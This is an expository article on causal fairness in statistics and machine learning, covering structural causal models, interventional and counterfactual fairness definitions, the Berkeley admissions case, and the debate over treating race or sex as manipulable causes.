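# Judging causal fairness from observational data when the sensitive attribute cannot be intervened on

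## What causal fairness asks and what an interventional distribution is

Causal fairness is an approach in statistics and machine learning that treats a decision, such as one on admission, credit or bail, as fair if it would have been the same had the person's race, sex or other sensitive attribute been different. Purely statistical definitions of fairness compare observed outcomes between groups, such as a university's admission rates for men and women. Because a causal definition concerns a hypothetical change, applying it requires assumptions about what affects what, as well as data.

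Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the standard example of why the difference matters. For fall 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44 percent of male applicants (3,738 of 8,442) and about 35 percent of female applicants (1,494 of 4,321). Two years later, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that 277 more women would have been admitted if both sexes had had equal chances. Because departments make the decisions, they looked for the departments responsible but found few. Of the 85 departments that allowed a comparison, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected (26 too few in all) and six admitted significantly fewer men (64 too few).

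The explanation was that men and women had applied to different places. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2 percent of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be hard to enter. Once Bickel and colleagues worked out the expected numbers department by department, the shortfall of 277 women became a surplus of 60. The pattern is plain in the six largest departments, which Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, tabulate:

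| Department | A | B | C | D | E | F | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men applying | 825 | 560 | 325 | 417 | 191 | 373 | 2,691 |
| Women applying | 108 | 25 | 593 | 375 | 393 | 341 | 1,835 |
| Men admitted | 62% | 63% | 37% | 33% | 28% | 6% | 45% |
| Women admitted | 82% | 68% | 34% | 35% | 24% | 7% | 30% |

Just over half of the men applied to departments A or B, the two easiest to enter, compared with about 7 percent of the women. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions, the departments overall would have admitted 39 percent of the men and 43 percent of the women. Statisticians call such a reversal between pooled and separate figures Simpson's paradox.

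Clearing the university of discrimination requires assuming, as Bickel and colleagues state, that the men and women who applied within each discipline were equally qualified. If the few women who applied to engineering in 1973 were stronger than the men, equal admission rates would be a sign of discrimination. Or if some departments were known for treating women badly and women stayed away as a result, the small number of female applicants would be part of the discrimination and could not excuse it. Either situation could produce the percentages in the table. The original paper ends with the causal claim that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields, which still attributes the disparity to a cause, but one earlier in life.

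### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model is a way of writing such stories down exactly. In the definition that Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, adopt, it has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- observed variables V;
- for each observed variable, a function that computes its value from some of the other observed variables and from its own background variables;
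- a probability distribution over U.

The model works like a computer program that draws the background values at random, evaluates the functions in order, and outputs one person's record. Many runs give the observational distribution, meaning the joint probabilities of the variables when nobody intervenes.

Plečko and Bareinboim write a small model of this kind for Berkeley. S is 1 for men and 0 for women, D is 1 for a science department and 0 for arts and humanities, and Y is 1 for admission. Each background variable is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others.

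- S = 1 if U_S < 0.5
- D = 1 if U_D < 0.5 + λS
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + αS + βD

A man's chance of admission is 0.1 + α + β(0.5 + λ) and a woman's is 0.1 + 0.5β, so the gap between them is α + λβ. Here α is the weight the committees give to sex, and λβ is the effect of sex through choice of department. If α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 percentage points, roughly that of the six largest departments, even though no committee considers sex. If α = 0.14, λ = 0 and β is still 0.7, the gap is again 14 points, but every committee favors men. Both cases produce the same two admission rates, so someone who knows only those rates cannot tell which case holds.

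A causal graph omits the model's numerical values and has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first appears in the function for the second. It contains no cycles. The Berkeley graph has the arrows S → D, D → Y and S → Y. An arrow permits an effect but doesn't guarantee one, since α may be zero. The analyst makes the real assumptions by leaving arrows out, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect.

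Department choice is a mediator here, a variable through which one variable affects another. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Plečko and Bareinboim discuss both with COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. The share of defendants COMPAS put in the high-risk class was 9 percentage points higher for non-white defendants than for white ones. In their graph, prior offense counts are mediators between race and the risk class. Race does not affect a person's age, but the two may be correlated for historical reasons outside the model, and age affects the prediction. Whatever causes that correlation is a confounder, and it may account for some of the 9-point difference.

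A proxy is any variable that carries information about S. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), a paper on repairing biased training data, describes an admissions office that removes sex from the files but still sees applicants' hobbies. If hobbies differ by sex, they are a proxy, and since they affect the decision, they are also a mediator. Amazon faced this risk with a system for scoring job applicants, which it began building in 2014 and trained on ten years of its own recruiting data. By 2015 it had found that the system favored men. It edited the system to ignore gender but had no guarantee that other words in a résumé would not reveal it, and it abandoned the project in 2017.

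### Setting a value and observing it

The do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, turns "what if S were different?" into a calculation. To carry out do(s), one deletes the function that normally determines S, writes the constant s in its place, leaves every other function alone and runs the model again. On the graph this means erasing all arrows into S and fixing its value. The resulting probabilities, P(y | do(s)), form the interventional distribution. (Scholars dispute whether race or sex is something that anyone could set; the notation takes for granted that it is.)

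P(y | s) is a different quantity. It is the frequency of outcome y among the people who happen to have S = s. P(y | do(s)) is the frequency of y if everyone had S = s, with all the consequences for the variables further down the arrows. Take a graph in which a confounder Z affects both S and Y, and S affects Y. Then

- P(y | s) = Σ_z P(y | s, z) P(z | s)
- P(y | do(s)) = Σ_z P(y | s, z) P(z)

The two sums differ only in their weights. The first weights each value of Z by its probability among people with S = s, and the second by its probability in the whole population, because setting S by intervention gives no information about Z.

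*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) uses linear equations to show how setting S differs from observing it. With every coefficient equal to 1 and S treated as a numerical trait, the model is Z = U_Z, S = Z + U_S and Y = S + Z + U_Y, where the background terms are independent standard normal variables. Setting S to s gives Y an average of s. Observing S = s gives an average of 1.5s, because a person with a high S tends to have a high Z as well (s/2 on average), and Z raises Y separately. If S is removed from the equation for Y, it no longer has any effect on Y, but the average Y among people observed with S = s is still 0.5s.

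If nothing in the model affects S, there is no arrow into S to erase, so P(y | do(s)) equals P(y | s). This holds in the small Berkeley model, so the 14-point gap there is an effect of sex on admission. The gap alone does not show how sex affects admission.

### Open and blocked paths

The paths in a causal graph also show which variables should be correlated. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Association can pass along an open path but not a blocked one.

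The path S → D → Y is open, and conditioning on D, that is, comparing only people with the same D, blocks it. Likewise, the path S ← Z → Y, where Z is a common cause, is open, and conditioning on Z blocks it. In S → D ← Q, both arrows point into D, which makes D a collider. This path is blocked unless one conditions on D or on something that D affects, because two unrelated causes become correlated among cases with the same value of their shared effect. A longer path is open if one conditions on each collider along it (or on an effect of that collider) and on nothing else along it. If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, the graph implies that those two are independent given the set.

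Conditioning on a collider can make a fair process look discriminatory. Salimi and colleagues describe a college where both departments admit all qualified applicants and only those. To reproduce their admission rates, suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and half of each group are qualified. Fifty women apply to department A, 40 of them qualified, and 50 to department B, 10 of them qualified. Ten men apply to A, all of them qualified, and 90 apply to B, 40 of them qualified. Department A then admits 80 percent of its women and 100 percent of its men, and department B admits 20 percent of its women and 44 percent of its men. Women do worse in both departments, although neither department considers sex and the college as a whole admits half of the women and half of the men. Department is a collider because sex and qualification both affect it, so splitting the figures by department opens the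 path from sex to department to qualification to admission.

So comparing men and women within departments, the step that cleared Berkeley, can also mislead. It isolates the committees' own treatment of sex only if no unrecorded variable affects both where people apply and whether they get in. State of residence could be such a variable. Intervening on department avoids this problem. If one could assign every applicant to department A, being in A would no longer indicate anything about an applicant's qualifications, and A would admit half the women and half the men.

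### The definitions of fairness

From here on Ŷ stands for a classifier's decision, and ŷ for one of its values. The total effect of S on the decision is

P(ŷ | do(s)) − P(ŷ | do(s′)),

the difference that changing S makes over all causal routes together. One might call a decision fair when this is zero. Salimi and colleagues show with two departments why that will not do. Department A admits only qualified men and department B only qualified women. Applicants choose between them by the toss of a coin, and half of all applicants are qualified, independently of sex and department. Set everyone's sex to male, and the applicants who get in are the qualified ones who chose A, a quarter of the total. Set it to female, and the qualified ones who chose B get in, again a quarter. (The paper prints one half for both rates, but its own assumptions give one quarter; the two are equal either way.) The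 total effect is zero, and yet each department shuts out one sex completely.

Bickel and colleagues warned of this in 1975 with two invented departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". One admits 50 too few women and the other 50 too many, so the measure of bias for the whole campus is zero.

The remedy is to hold other variables fixed by intervention while changing S. For a set K of variables other than S and Ŷ, Salimi and colleagues call a decision K-fair if, for every setting k of those variables and every decision ŷ,

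P(ŷ | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = P(ŷ | do(S = 1), do(K = k)).

Interventional fairness is K-fairness for every possible K, including the empty set. The two-department college is not interventionally fair because, when everyone is sent to department A, the admission rate is one half if S is set to male and zero if S is set to female.

Barring exact cancellations, interventional fairness rules out every causal route from S to the decision, even harmless ones. The small Berkeley model with α = 0 violates it because men apply more often to the departments that admit more people. Justifiable fairness relaxes this requirement. The user names a set A of admissible attributes, through which S may influence the decision, and the decision must be K-fair for every K that contains all of A. (The set A is unrelated to department A.) If there are no admissible attributes, the two definitions are the same.

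With department as the admissible attribute, the model with α = 0 is justifiably fair and the model with α = 0.14 is not. The two-department college still fails, as it should, because sex affects admission there directly rather than through applicants' choice of department. The requirement also covers sets larger than A because effects can cancel across the values of an inadmissible variable, as they do across departments in that college.

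If every directed path (one whose arrows all point forward) from S to the decision in the graph passes through an admissible attribute, the decision is justifiably fair. Fixing the admissible attributes erases the arrows into them, which cuts each of those paths. The converse requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel.

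All of this concerns populations. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, concerns the individual. Write Ŷ_{S←s′}(U) for the decision that a person with background U would receive if S were set to s′. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for all x, s, s′ and ŷ,

P(Ŷ_{S←s}(U) = ŷ | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s′}(U) = ŷ | X = x, S = s).

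Both sides condition on the same facts about the person, including the actual value of S. The calculation has three steps, illustrated here for a woman who applied to arts and humanities in the Berkeley model with α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, with the model's admission rule as the predictor. The first step uses what is known about her to update the background variables, which places her U_D between 0.5 and 1. The second sets S to male, which raises the threshold for choosing science from 0.5 to 0.7. The third calculates the consequences. The chance that she would have chosen science is 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent, so her chance of admission would have been 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.38, compared with 0.1 as a woman. The rule is not counterfactually fair to her, although it is justifiably fair with department as the admissible attribute. Kusner and colleagues also give a path-dependent version, which keeps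 chosen variables such as department at their actual values and so does not count this difference as unfair.

Counterfactual fairness compares the decision a person receives with the one the same person would have received had S been different. This is easily confused with comparing two people who have the same features but different S. Kusner and colleagues show the difference with an example from car insurance. Suppose a taste for red cars, X, depends on race, S, and aggressive driving, U, through X = S + U, and only aggressive driving causes accidents. A driver with S = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. Had S been 0, U would still be 2, but X would have been 2. A premium based on U is therefore counterfactually fair, and one based on X is not. Now compare drivers with X = 3 under do(S = 1) and under do(S = 0). The first have U = 2 and the second have U = 3, so they are different people and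 their fair premiums differ. The insurer cannot see U but can compute it as X − S. It therefore has to use race to subtract its influence from the premium, and deleting race from the data would make the premium unfair.

A rule can be counterfactually fair even if each individual's result depends on their sex. Suppose a rule tosses a hidden coin and admits only men on heads and only women on tails. Every applicant has a one-half chance of admission whatever the value of S, so the rule is interventionally fair if there are no other variables. Salimi and colleagues point out that it is also counterfactually fair, since that definition compares probabilities. Yet each applicant would have received the opposite result had their sex been different. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter condition, under which an applicant's actual and counterfactual decisions must agree with probability one.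 Salimi and colleagues write that this condition also fails to rule out the example, but the rule violates the condition as written, because the two decisions never agree for a given toss.

No experiment could detect such a rule while the coin stays hidden, because a second rule that ignores sex and admits everyone on heads has the same interventional distribution. Loftus and colleagues explain that different structural equations can produce the same distribution under every intervention but different counterfactual outcomes for individuals. Claims about what would have happened to a particular person therefore rest on assumptions that even a perfect randomized trial cannot test.

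### Which influences are acceptable

Justifiable fairness depends on which attributes are considered admissible, and data cannot settle that. Salimi and colleagues require the user to supply the list. Data may help to establish that sex affects choice of department and that department affects admission, but whether a university may allow sex to affect admission in this way is a moral or legal question.

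People who agree on the graph still disagree about whether the outcome is fair. Kusner and colleagues judged the higher rejection rate of women at Berkeley acceptable if one regards the choice of department as under the applicant's control. A year later, the same four researchers stressed in Loftus and colleagues that outside influences, such as gender norms and a lack of role models, affect applicants' choices, and that one can still judge the outcome unfair. Courts face the same problem. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employer required a high school diploma for better-paid jobs, which excluded black workers far more often than white ones. The graph has the same shape as the Berkeley graph, with education in place of department. The US Supreme Court rejected education as a justification because the company had not shown that the diploma was related to doing the work.

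### Recorded decisions and predictions

All these definitions can apply to Y, the outcome in the records, or to Ŷ, the output of a classifier, and one can be fair when the other is not. In the insurance example, race has no effect on accidents, so Y is fair, but a premium Ŷ based on the color of the car is unfair. In other cases, Y itself is unfair. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrests, which are frequent in some neighborhoods because police patrol them more heavily. A classifier that reproduced those records perfectly would also reproduce the pattern of patrols. A classifier that uses only variables that S does not affect is counterfactually fair even if Y is unfair.

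Salimi and colleagues link the outcomes Y in the training data to the predictions Ŷ by assuming a "reasonable" classifier, one for which P(Ŷ = 1 | x) is close to P(Y = 1 | x). Certain properties of the training data then carry over to the predictions. An investigator can run a classifier on any input, but cannot rerun Berkeley's 1973 admissions committees on altered files. However, the classifier covers only the last step, from features to decision. The effect of S on Ŷ depends just as much on how S shapes the features, which happens outside the program.

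## Whether race or sex can be treated as something one intervenes on

The notation P(y | do(s)) assumes that something could set S to s. This assumption is uncontroversial when S is a drug or a course of schooling. The best-known argument that it makes no sense for race or sex is in Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). People usually cite the argument by the motto "no causation without manipulation," which Holland had coined with his fellow statistician Donald Rubin, according to Greiner in *Causation and Manipulation*.

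The debate since then has often failed to separate three questions: whether "the effect of race" means anything definite, which effect matters for a charge of discrimination, and whether anyone can estimate that effect from data. Holland's argument is only about the first question. He accepts experiments that ethics or practical obstacles would always prevent, as long as one can conceive of them, but he argues that there is no conceivable experiment for race.

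### Holland's argument

Holland starts with units, such as people or plots of land, and two treatments, t and c. Each unit u has two potential outcomes, Y_t(u) if it receives t and Y_c(u) if it receives c. The effect of t on u is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, but an experimenter can estimate the average difference by giving t to some units and c to others.

1. An effect on a unit is a comparison of its outcomes under two treatments.
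2. The comparison makes sense only if that same unit could have received either treatment, at least in principle.
3. Nobody could have received another race or sex, because a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit.
4. Race and sex therefore have no effects in this sense.

Holland treats the relation between such an attribute and an outcome as association only. He compares three explanations of why a student did well on an exam. "She was coached by her teacher" is causal, since the teacher might not have coached her. "She is a woman" means only that women did better than men on average. He leaves "She studied for it" unresolved, because studying is voluntary, and preventing her from studying would replace her choice with something imposed on her.

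Critics seldom dispute that effects are comparisons, and the definitions of fairness in the previous section also rely on this idea. In *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) side with Marini and Singer, who held that people's internal attributes are causes just as much as the experiences imposed on them. This broadens the meaning of "cause" but doesn't specify which comparison defines the effect of an attribute such as race or sex.

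The requirement that a unit could have received either treatment excludes much more than race. Holland uses it to reject the hypothesis that children's achievement affects which secondary school they choose, because he finds it hard to conceive of achievement as a treatment. That is an ordinary hypothesis, so a rule that excludes it looks too strict. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives a reason for keeping a weaker requirement. In a drug trial, one can ask whether the drug made people recover or whether they would have recovered anyway. This question has an answer because the drug can vary while everything else about the two groups stays the same on average. If membership in a group could not vary without changing every other fact about a person, there would be no difference between membership causing an outcome and only being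 evidence for it. On this view, race can count as a cause if it could vary separately from a person's other properties, whether or not anyone could make it vary.

The claim that nobody could have had another race is harder to assess, because "having another race" covers many different changes. Weinberger discusses an imaginary experiment in which someone alters a fetus's genes so that the child grows up with a different race, understood biologically. Even if she were still the same child, the experiment would not help decide whether an employer discriminated against her last week, since after a lifetime as a member of another race she might never have applied for the job. One could instead imagine changing her appearance, what the employer believes about her, or the racial disparities of the society she lives in. Each change is a separate experiment with its own result. So Holland is right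 that "the effect of race" is not well defined on its own, but the reason is that the phrase has too many meanings, and one can fix that by naming the change.

### Saying what would change

Pearl does not require that a cause be manipulable. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) cites his example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although nobody can move it. Since do(s) is an operation on a model's equations, the effect of S is defined once someone writes down a model that contains S. The question becomes whether the model is right about what race affects, rather than whether this person could have been of another race. That is an improvement, because people can find evidence for or against an arrow in the model. However, the equations yield a number for any variable, and the arithmetic does not tie that number to a particular change in the world. There is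 little doubt about what a lighter moon would be, but the dispute about race was over what changing it would mean.

In 2011, Greiner and Rubin kept Holland's requirement but changed the treatment. They proposed manipulating the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. An employer who read one name at the top of a résumé could have read another, as happens in experiments that send out matched applications under different names. Both potential outcomes then belong to the same employer, and nobody has to change race. This narrows the question, because everything that happened before the employer perceived the applicant's race counts as fixed. Weinberger illustrates this with a graph in which race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications. If earlier discrimination kept an applicant from getting those qualifications, this employer's current perception did not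 cause that. Perception can therefore replace race on the direct route but not on the route through qualifications.

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) proposed another way to interpret an estimated effect of race. As Madras and colleagues summarize it, the estimate can describe the effect of intervening on changeable variables related to race, such as income or education, rather than the result of a hypothetical experiment on race itself. This interpretation requires certain assumptions about the causal graph.

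In both versions of the Berkeley model from the previous section, men's admission rate is 14 points higher than women's. Suppose the university could persuade women to choose science as often as men do. In the version where committees ignore sex (α = 0, λ = 0.2, β = 0.7), the gap would disappear. In the version where they favor men (α = 0.14, λ = 0), women already choose science as often as men, so the gap would remain at 14 points. Both results are effects of a policy that somebody could try. The question is now how much of a disparity a given policy would remove. In less simple settings, the disparity that remains is not necessarily discrimination, because the groups may differ in other ways.

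Suk and Lyu apply the same thinking to exam questions. On a basketball problem in an SAT mathematics exam of the 1980s, about 27 percent more boys than girls gave the right answer. It is unclear what it would mean to ask how a girl would have answered as a boy, so Suk and Lyu replace sex with one component of it, exposure to sports, and ask how she would have answered with the exposure typical of boys. The exam's writers could use the answer to decide what to change. But the method assumes that the component always coincides with sex in the recorded data, so no recorded girl has the boys' value. The choice of exposure to sports over some other component therefore has to come from knowledge about the exam question.

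Sen and Wasow (2016) described race as a composite, a "bundle of sticks," with some elements easier to change than others. On this view, an experiment changes one element and measures only that element's effect. Weinberger objects that this doesn't explain why such experiments are designed as they are. An experimenter who changes the name on a résumé has no particular interest in names, and chooses the new one because employers will take it as a sign of race.

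Weinberger's own proposal treats the name as a signal of race instead of a part of it. An ordinary intervention would assign names without regard to race, so the names would carry no information about race. A signal manipulation instead gives the name the value it would have had if the applicant's race had been different. This measures an effect of race, transmitted by whatever signals the decision-maker receives. Weinberger compares this to the effect of authenticity on the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but one can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The value of authenticity is a social convention, but being authentic is still different from being labeled correctly.

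The proposal works best when there are few signals. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics commissioned a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. This may not show that viewers had not held Clinton's sex against her, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's. A fair comparison might have required the actor to smile less, and perhaps to change his other gestures too. Weinberger concedes that as these adjustments accumulate, asking how viewers would have treated Clinton as a man becomes hard to tell apart from asking how a society treats male and female politicians in general. He thinks the causal claim then no longer has a clear meaning. He also concedes that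 his account cannot separate the influence of race from that of class.

### Whether the other features are part of race

Most of these proposals change one thing and hold other things fixed. Some constructivist critics object to holding the other things fixed. Kohler-Hausmann, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, writes that the debate over manipulability "has proceeded on the wrong terms." In her view, the real problem is a mistaken theory of what race is, not the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. Pearl's *Causality* proposes a test for employment discrimination that asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the worker's race had been different and everything else had been the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, relays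 the objection that this test reduces race to skin type.

Constructivists hold that racial categories exist because of how a society sorts and treats people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) defend a "thick" version of this view in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, arguing that the social facts attached to a category are part of the category. On this view, where its members tend to live and how often the police arrest them are part of what the category is, rather than being simply effects of a separate fact about skin color or ancestry. If this is right, drawing an arrow from race to neighborhood in a causal diagram is a mistake, because a thing does not cause its own parts. Comparing a Black person and a white person with the same neighborhood and the same record would also leave out much of what race consists of.

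Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to file charges. The standard analysis compares the decision the prosecutor would make on a Black arrestee with the one on a white arrestee when all the other features of the file, x, are the same:

E[Y(Black, x) − Y(white, x)].

Suppose the arrest in both files took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood of Brooklyn. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that a Black arrestee there is "expected" and a white one "unexpected." The prosecutor may therefore infer different things from the same address, which makes the comparison less equal than it looks.

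An example with invented figures illustrates the disagreement. Suppose prosecutors charge 60 percent of the people arrested in Brownsville and 30 percent of those arrested on the Upper East Side, a rich and largely white part of Manhattan, whatever the arrestee's race. Of the Black arrestees, 80 percent were arrested in Brownsville and 20 percent on the Upper East Side; of the white arrestees, 10 percent were arrested in Brownsville and 90 percent on the Upper East Side. Overall, prosecutors then charge 54 percent of Black arrestees and 33 percent of white ones. The standard analysis attributes this 21-point gap to neighborhood. If, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view suggests, "from Brownsville" is part of what a prosecutor perceives in perceiving someone as Black, then that analysis has removed part of the effect of race.

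As evidence for the claim about perception, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which typically Black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal record. In other studies, observers were more likely to see a push as violent if a Black person did the pushing, and to classify people in high-status clothes as white. Researchers who control for record and income must therefore either assume, against this evidence, that perceiving race brings no beliefs about them, or accept that they are subtracting part of the effect they set out to measure. If they accept this, their reason for subtracting it must be an opinion about which differences justify different treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think such opinions are unavoidable in studying discrimination, and ask researchers to state them.

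Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman made a similar point about sex in 2020, using the case of a man fired for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, which suggests sex discrimination. But a woman married to a woman would also have been fired, which suggests that his sex was irrelevant. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the majority of the US Supreme Court found sex discrimination, while the dissenting justices preferred the second comparison, which holds sexual orientation fixed. No further fact about the employee would settle which comparison is right.

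All this shows that holding the address fixed is not neutral, but not that the resulting comparison is meaningless. Leavitt (2026) replies in *Which Effect of Race?* that an "unexpected" white arrestee is still white. Societies assign people to racial categories by descent, real or presumed, and changing a person's address doesn't change their descent. So a file can combine either race with any address, and the prosecutor would respond to each combination in some way.

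Weinberger answers with Kohler-Hausmann's own example of a society in which ordinary people step off the sidewalk for Royals, whom they recognize by their purple capes. Dressing a commoner in a cape is a good test of whether people on the sidewalk treat Royals differently, even though capes do not explain why Royals have privileges.

### All-else-equal and within-race effects

Leavitt argues that the constructivists and their opponents share a false assumption, namely that a causal effect of race has to hold everything else equal. His unit is one prosecutor reading one file. Write y_i(s, x) for the decision that unit i would produce if the file showed race s (1 for Black, 0 for white) and other features x. Two averages of these responses are

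- all-else-equal effect = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_x [y_i(1, x) − y_i(0, x)] ρ(x)
- within-race effect = (1/N) Σ_i [Σ_x y_i(1, x) q₁(x) − Σ_x y_i(0, x) q₀(x)]

Here ρ is one distribution of the other features, applied to both races, while q₁ and q₀ are separate distributions for Black and white arrestees. The researcher chooses all three. With the invented Brownsville figures, the all-else-equal effect is zero and the within-race effect is 21 points. The two effects are equal if the features have the same distribution in both groups or make no difference to the decision.

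The within-race effect is still causal, because it compares how the same prosecutors would respond to files typical of Black arrestees and to files typical of white ones. A raw difference in charging rates might arise because harsher prosecutors received more of the Black arrestees' files. In the Berkeley model, the corresponding effects of sex are α if all else is equal and 14 points if men and women keep their own distributions over departments. Unlike a total effect, a within-race or within-sex effect doesn't require race to have caused anyone's address or sex to have caused anyone's choice of department.

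Leavitt applies both definitions to an experiment that Zárate and colleagues published in 2024. A national sample of Hispanic adults in the United States listened to a campaign speech by a fictional politician, introduced either as Josh Martin, who is white, or as Josué Martínez, who is Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor voiced every version. Respondents then rated the candidate, and Leavitt expresses the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. For the distributions, he uses the 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates for the US House who aired advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

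| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Accent of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Accent of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |
| Both groups of real candidates together | 48% | 52% |

With the accent held equal, the Hispanic candidate has no advantage (all-else-equal effect −0.01, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). When each candidate has the accents of his own group, the Hispanic candidate averages about 0.60 and the Anglo candidate about 0.50 (within-race effect 0.10, 95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15). Leavitt concludes that the same experiment shows a preference for candidates of one's own ethnicity under the within-race definition but not under the all-else-equal definition.

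The table also shows that the 0.10 comes from respondents' preference for native Spanish, which they liked just as much from Josh Martin. Anyone who regards accent as separate from being Hispanic will call this a preference for native-sounding Spanish, and the ratings cannot disprove this. There was no all-else-equal effect in the two Spanish versions, but when the speech was entirely in English, Zárate and colleagues found that respondents preferred the Hispanic candidate.

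The experiment also bears on Greiner and Rubin's proposal, because respondents reported which race they thought the candidate was. Leavitt divides the effect of the name and label on the ratings by their effect on the share of respondents who perceived the candidate as Hispanic. This gives the average effect among people whose perception of race the label would change, provided it does not alter other people's impressions in some other way. The result is 0.14 in English (interval 0.08 to 0.20) and indistinguishable from zero in both Spanish versions.

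Perceived race also depended on the accent. When the Anglo candidate spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35 percent of respondents took the candidate for Hispanic, compared with 8 percent when the candidate spoke English. In a separate survey, people rated the name Josué as more foreign and more working-class than typically white names. So the label probably changed several perceptions at once, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would expect, and the experimenter could not control which ones. The 0.14 is an effect of perceived race, but probably not with all else equal.

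### Race as a higher-level variable

The constructivist objection also has a formal version, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) calls the modularity problem. In a causal model, one must be able to intervene on each variable separately. "Red" and "crimson" cannot both be variables in the same model, because nobody can turn a crimson object blue and leave it crimson. If having a name like Jamal is part of what it is to be Black, then race and name cannot both be variables in the same model either.

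Mossé and colleagues think that intervening on perceptions or signals of race, instead of race itself, doesn't solve this problem. If race is bound up with names and schooling, the perception of race will be bound up with the perception of names and schooling. If every such feature is merely a signal of race, then race itself is only appearance and ancestry, which is the thin view the constructivists reject.

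Their solution is to use two models at different levels of detail. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. A detailed model contains the exact shade, a simpler one contains only the color, and a function called an alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if intervening on the shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the color. Similarly, race can be a variable in a high-level model, with appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and social position as variables in a low-level model. An effect of race is then the effect of changing enough of the low-level features to change the person's race. Race still cannot change while all its parts stay the same, but this is no longer a problem because race and its parts are in separate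 models.

This works only if different ways of making the same high-level change have about the same effect. It doesn't matter to the bird whether crimson turns into cyan or turquoise. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of race. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé and replacing "Harvard" with "Howard" both make it more likely that the applicant is Black, but employers may respond differently to the two changes.

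Suppose that label and accent are both part of being Hispanic. In the campaign experiment, the Anglo candidate who speaks Spanish with an American accent has a rating of 0.49. His rating stays the same if only his label changes, but rises to 0.62 if his accent changes too. Either way the result is a Hispanic candidate, so the high-level model has no single value for the effect of being Hispanic in this setting. Whether race is a useful causal variable is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings.

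Mossé and colleagues also separate two causal claims that a charge of discrimination can involve. They borrow the example of Oona, a child who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*. She could have watched it if she had been an adult, or if her society had had different norms about childhood. Likewise, a person might have avoided worse treatment if her race had been different, or if race itself had been differently constituted. P(y | do(s)) concerns a change in the person's race under existing norms, and a change in the norms requires a different model.

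### Choosing an effect and estimating it

There are therefore many well-defined effects of race, and the choice among them depends on which differences one thinks may justify different treatment, much like the choice of admissible attributes in justifiable fairness. Leavitt allows for mixed effects, which hold some features equal and let others follow each group's own distribution. Health care research already uses them. The US Institute of Medicine does not count a racial difference in care as a disparity if it reflects patients' clinical needs or preferences. McGuire and colleagues accordingly held health status equal in a 2006 study and let income and similar features differ by race. Someone who thinks prosecutors may consider an arrestee's record but not the neighborhood would hold the record equal and let the neighborhood differ by race. Someone who thinks the record mostly reflects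 how heavily the police patrol that neighborhood would let both differ.

An experimenter can hold a feature fixed and still consider it part of the category being studied. Mossé and colleagues imagine a hiring experiment in which a male and a female actor both wear skirts to interviews. The experimenter may well believe that norms about dress are part of gender, and may have chosen this comparison to find out how employers treat men who break those norms.

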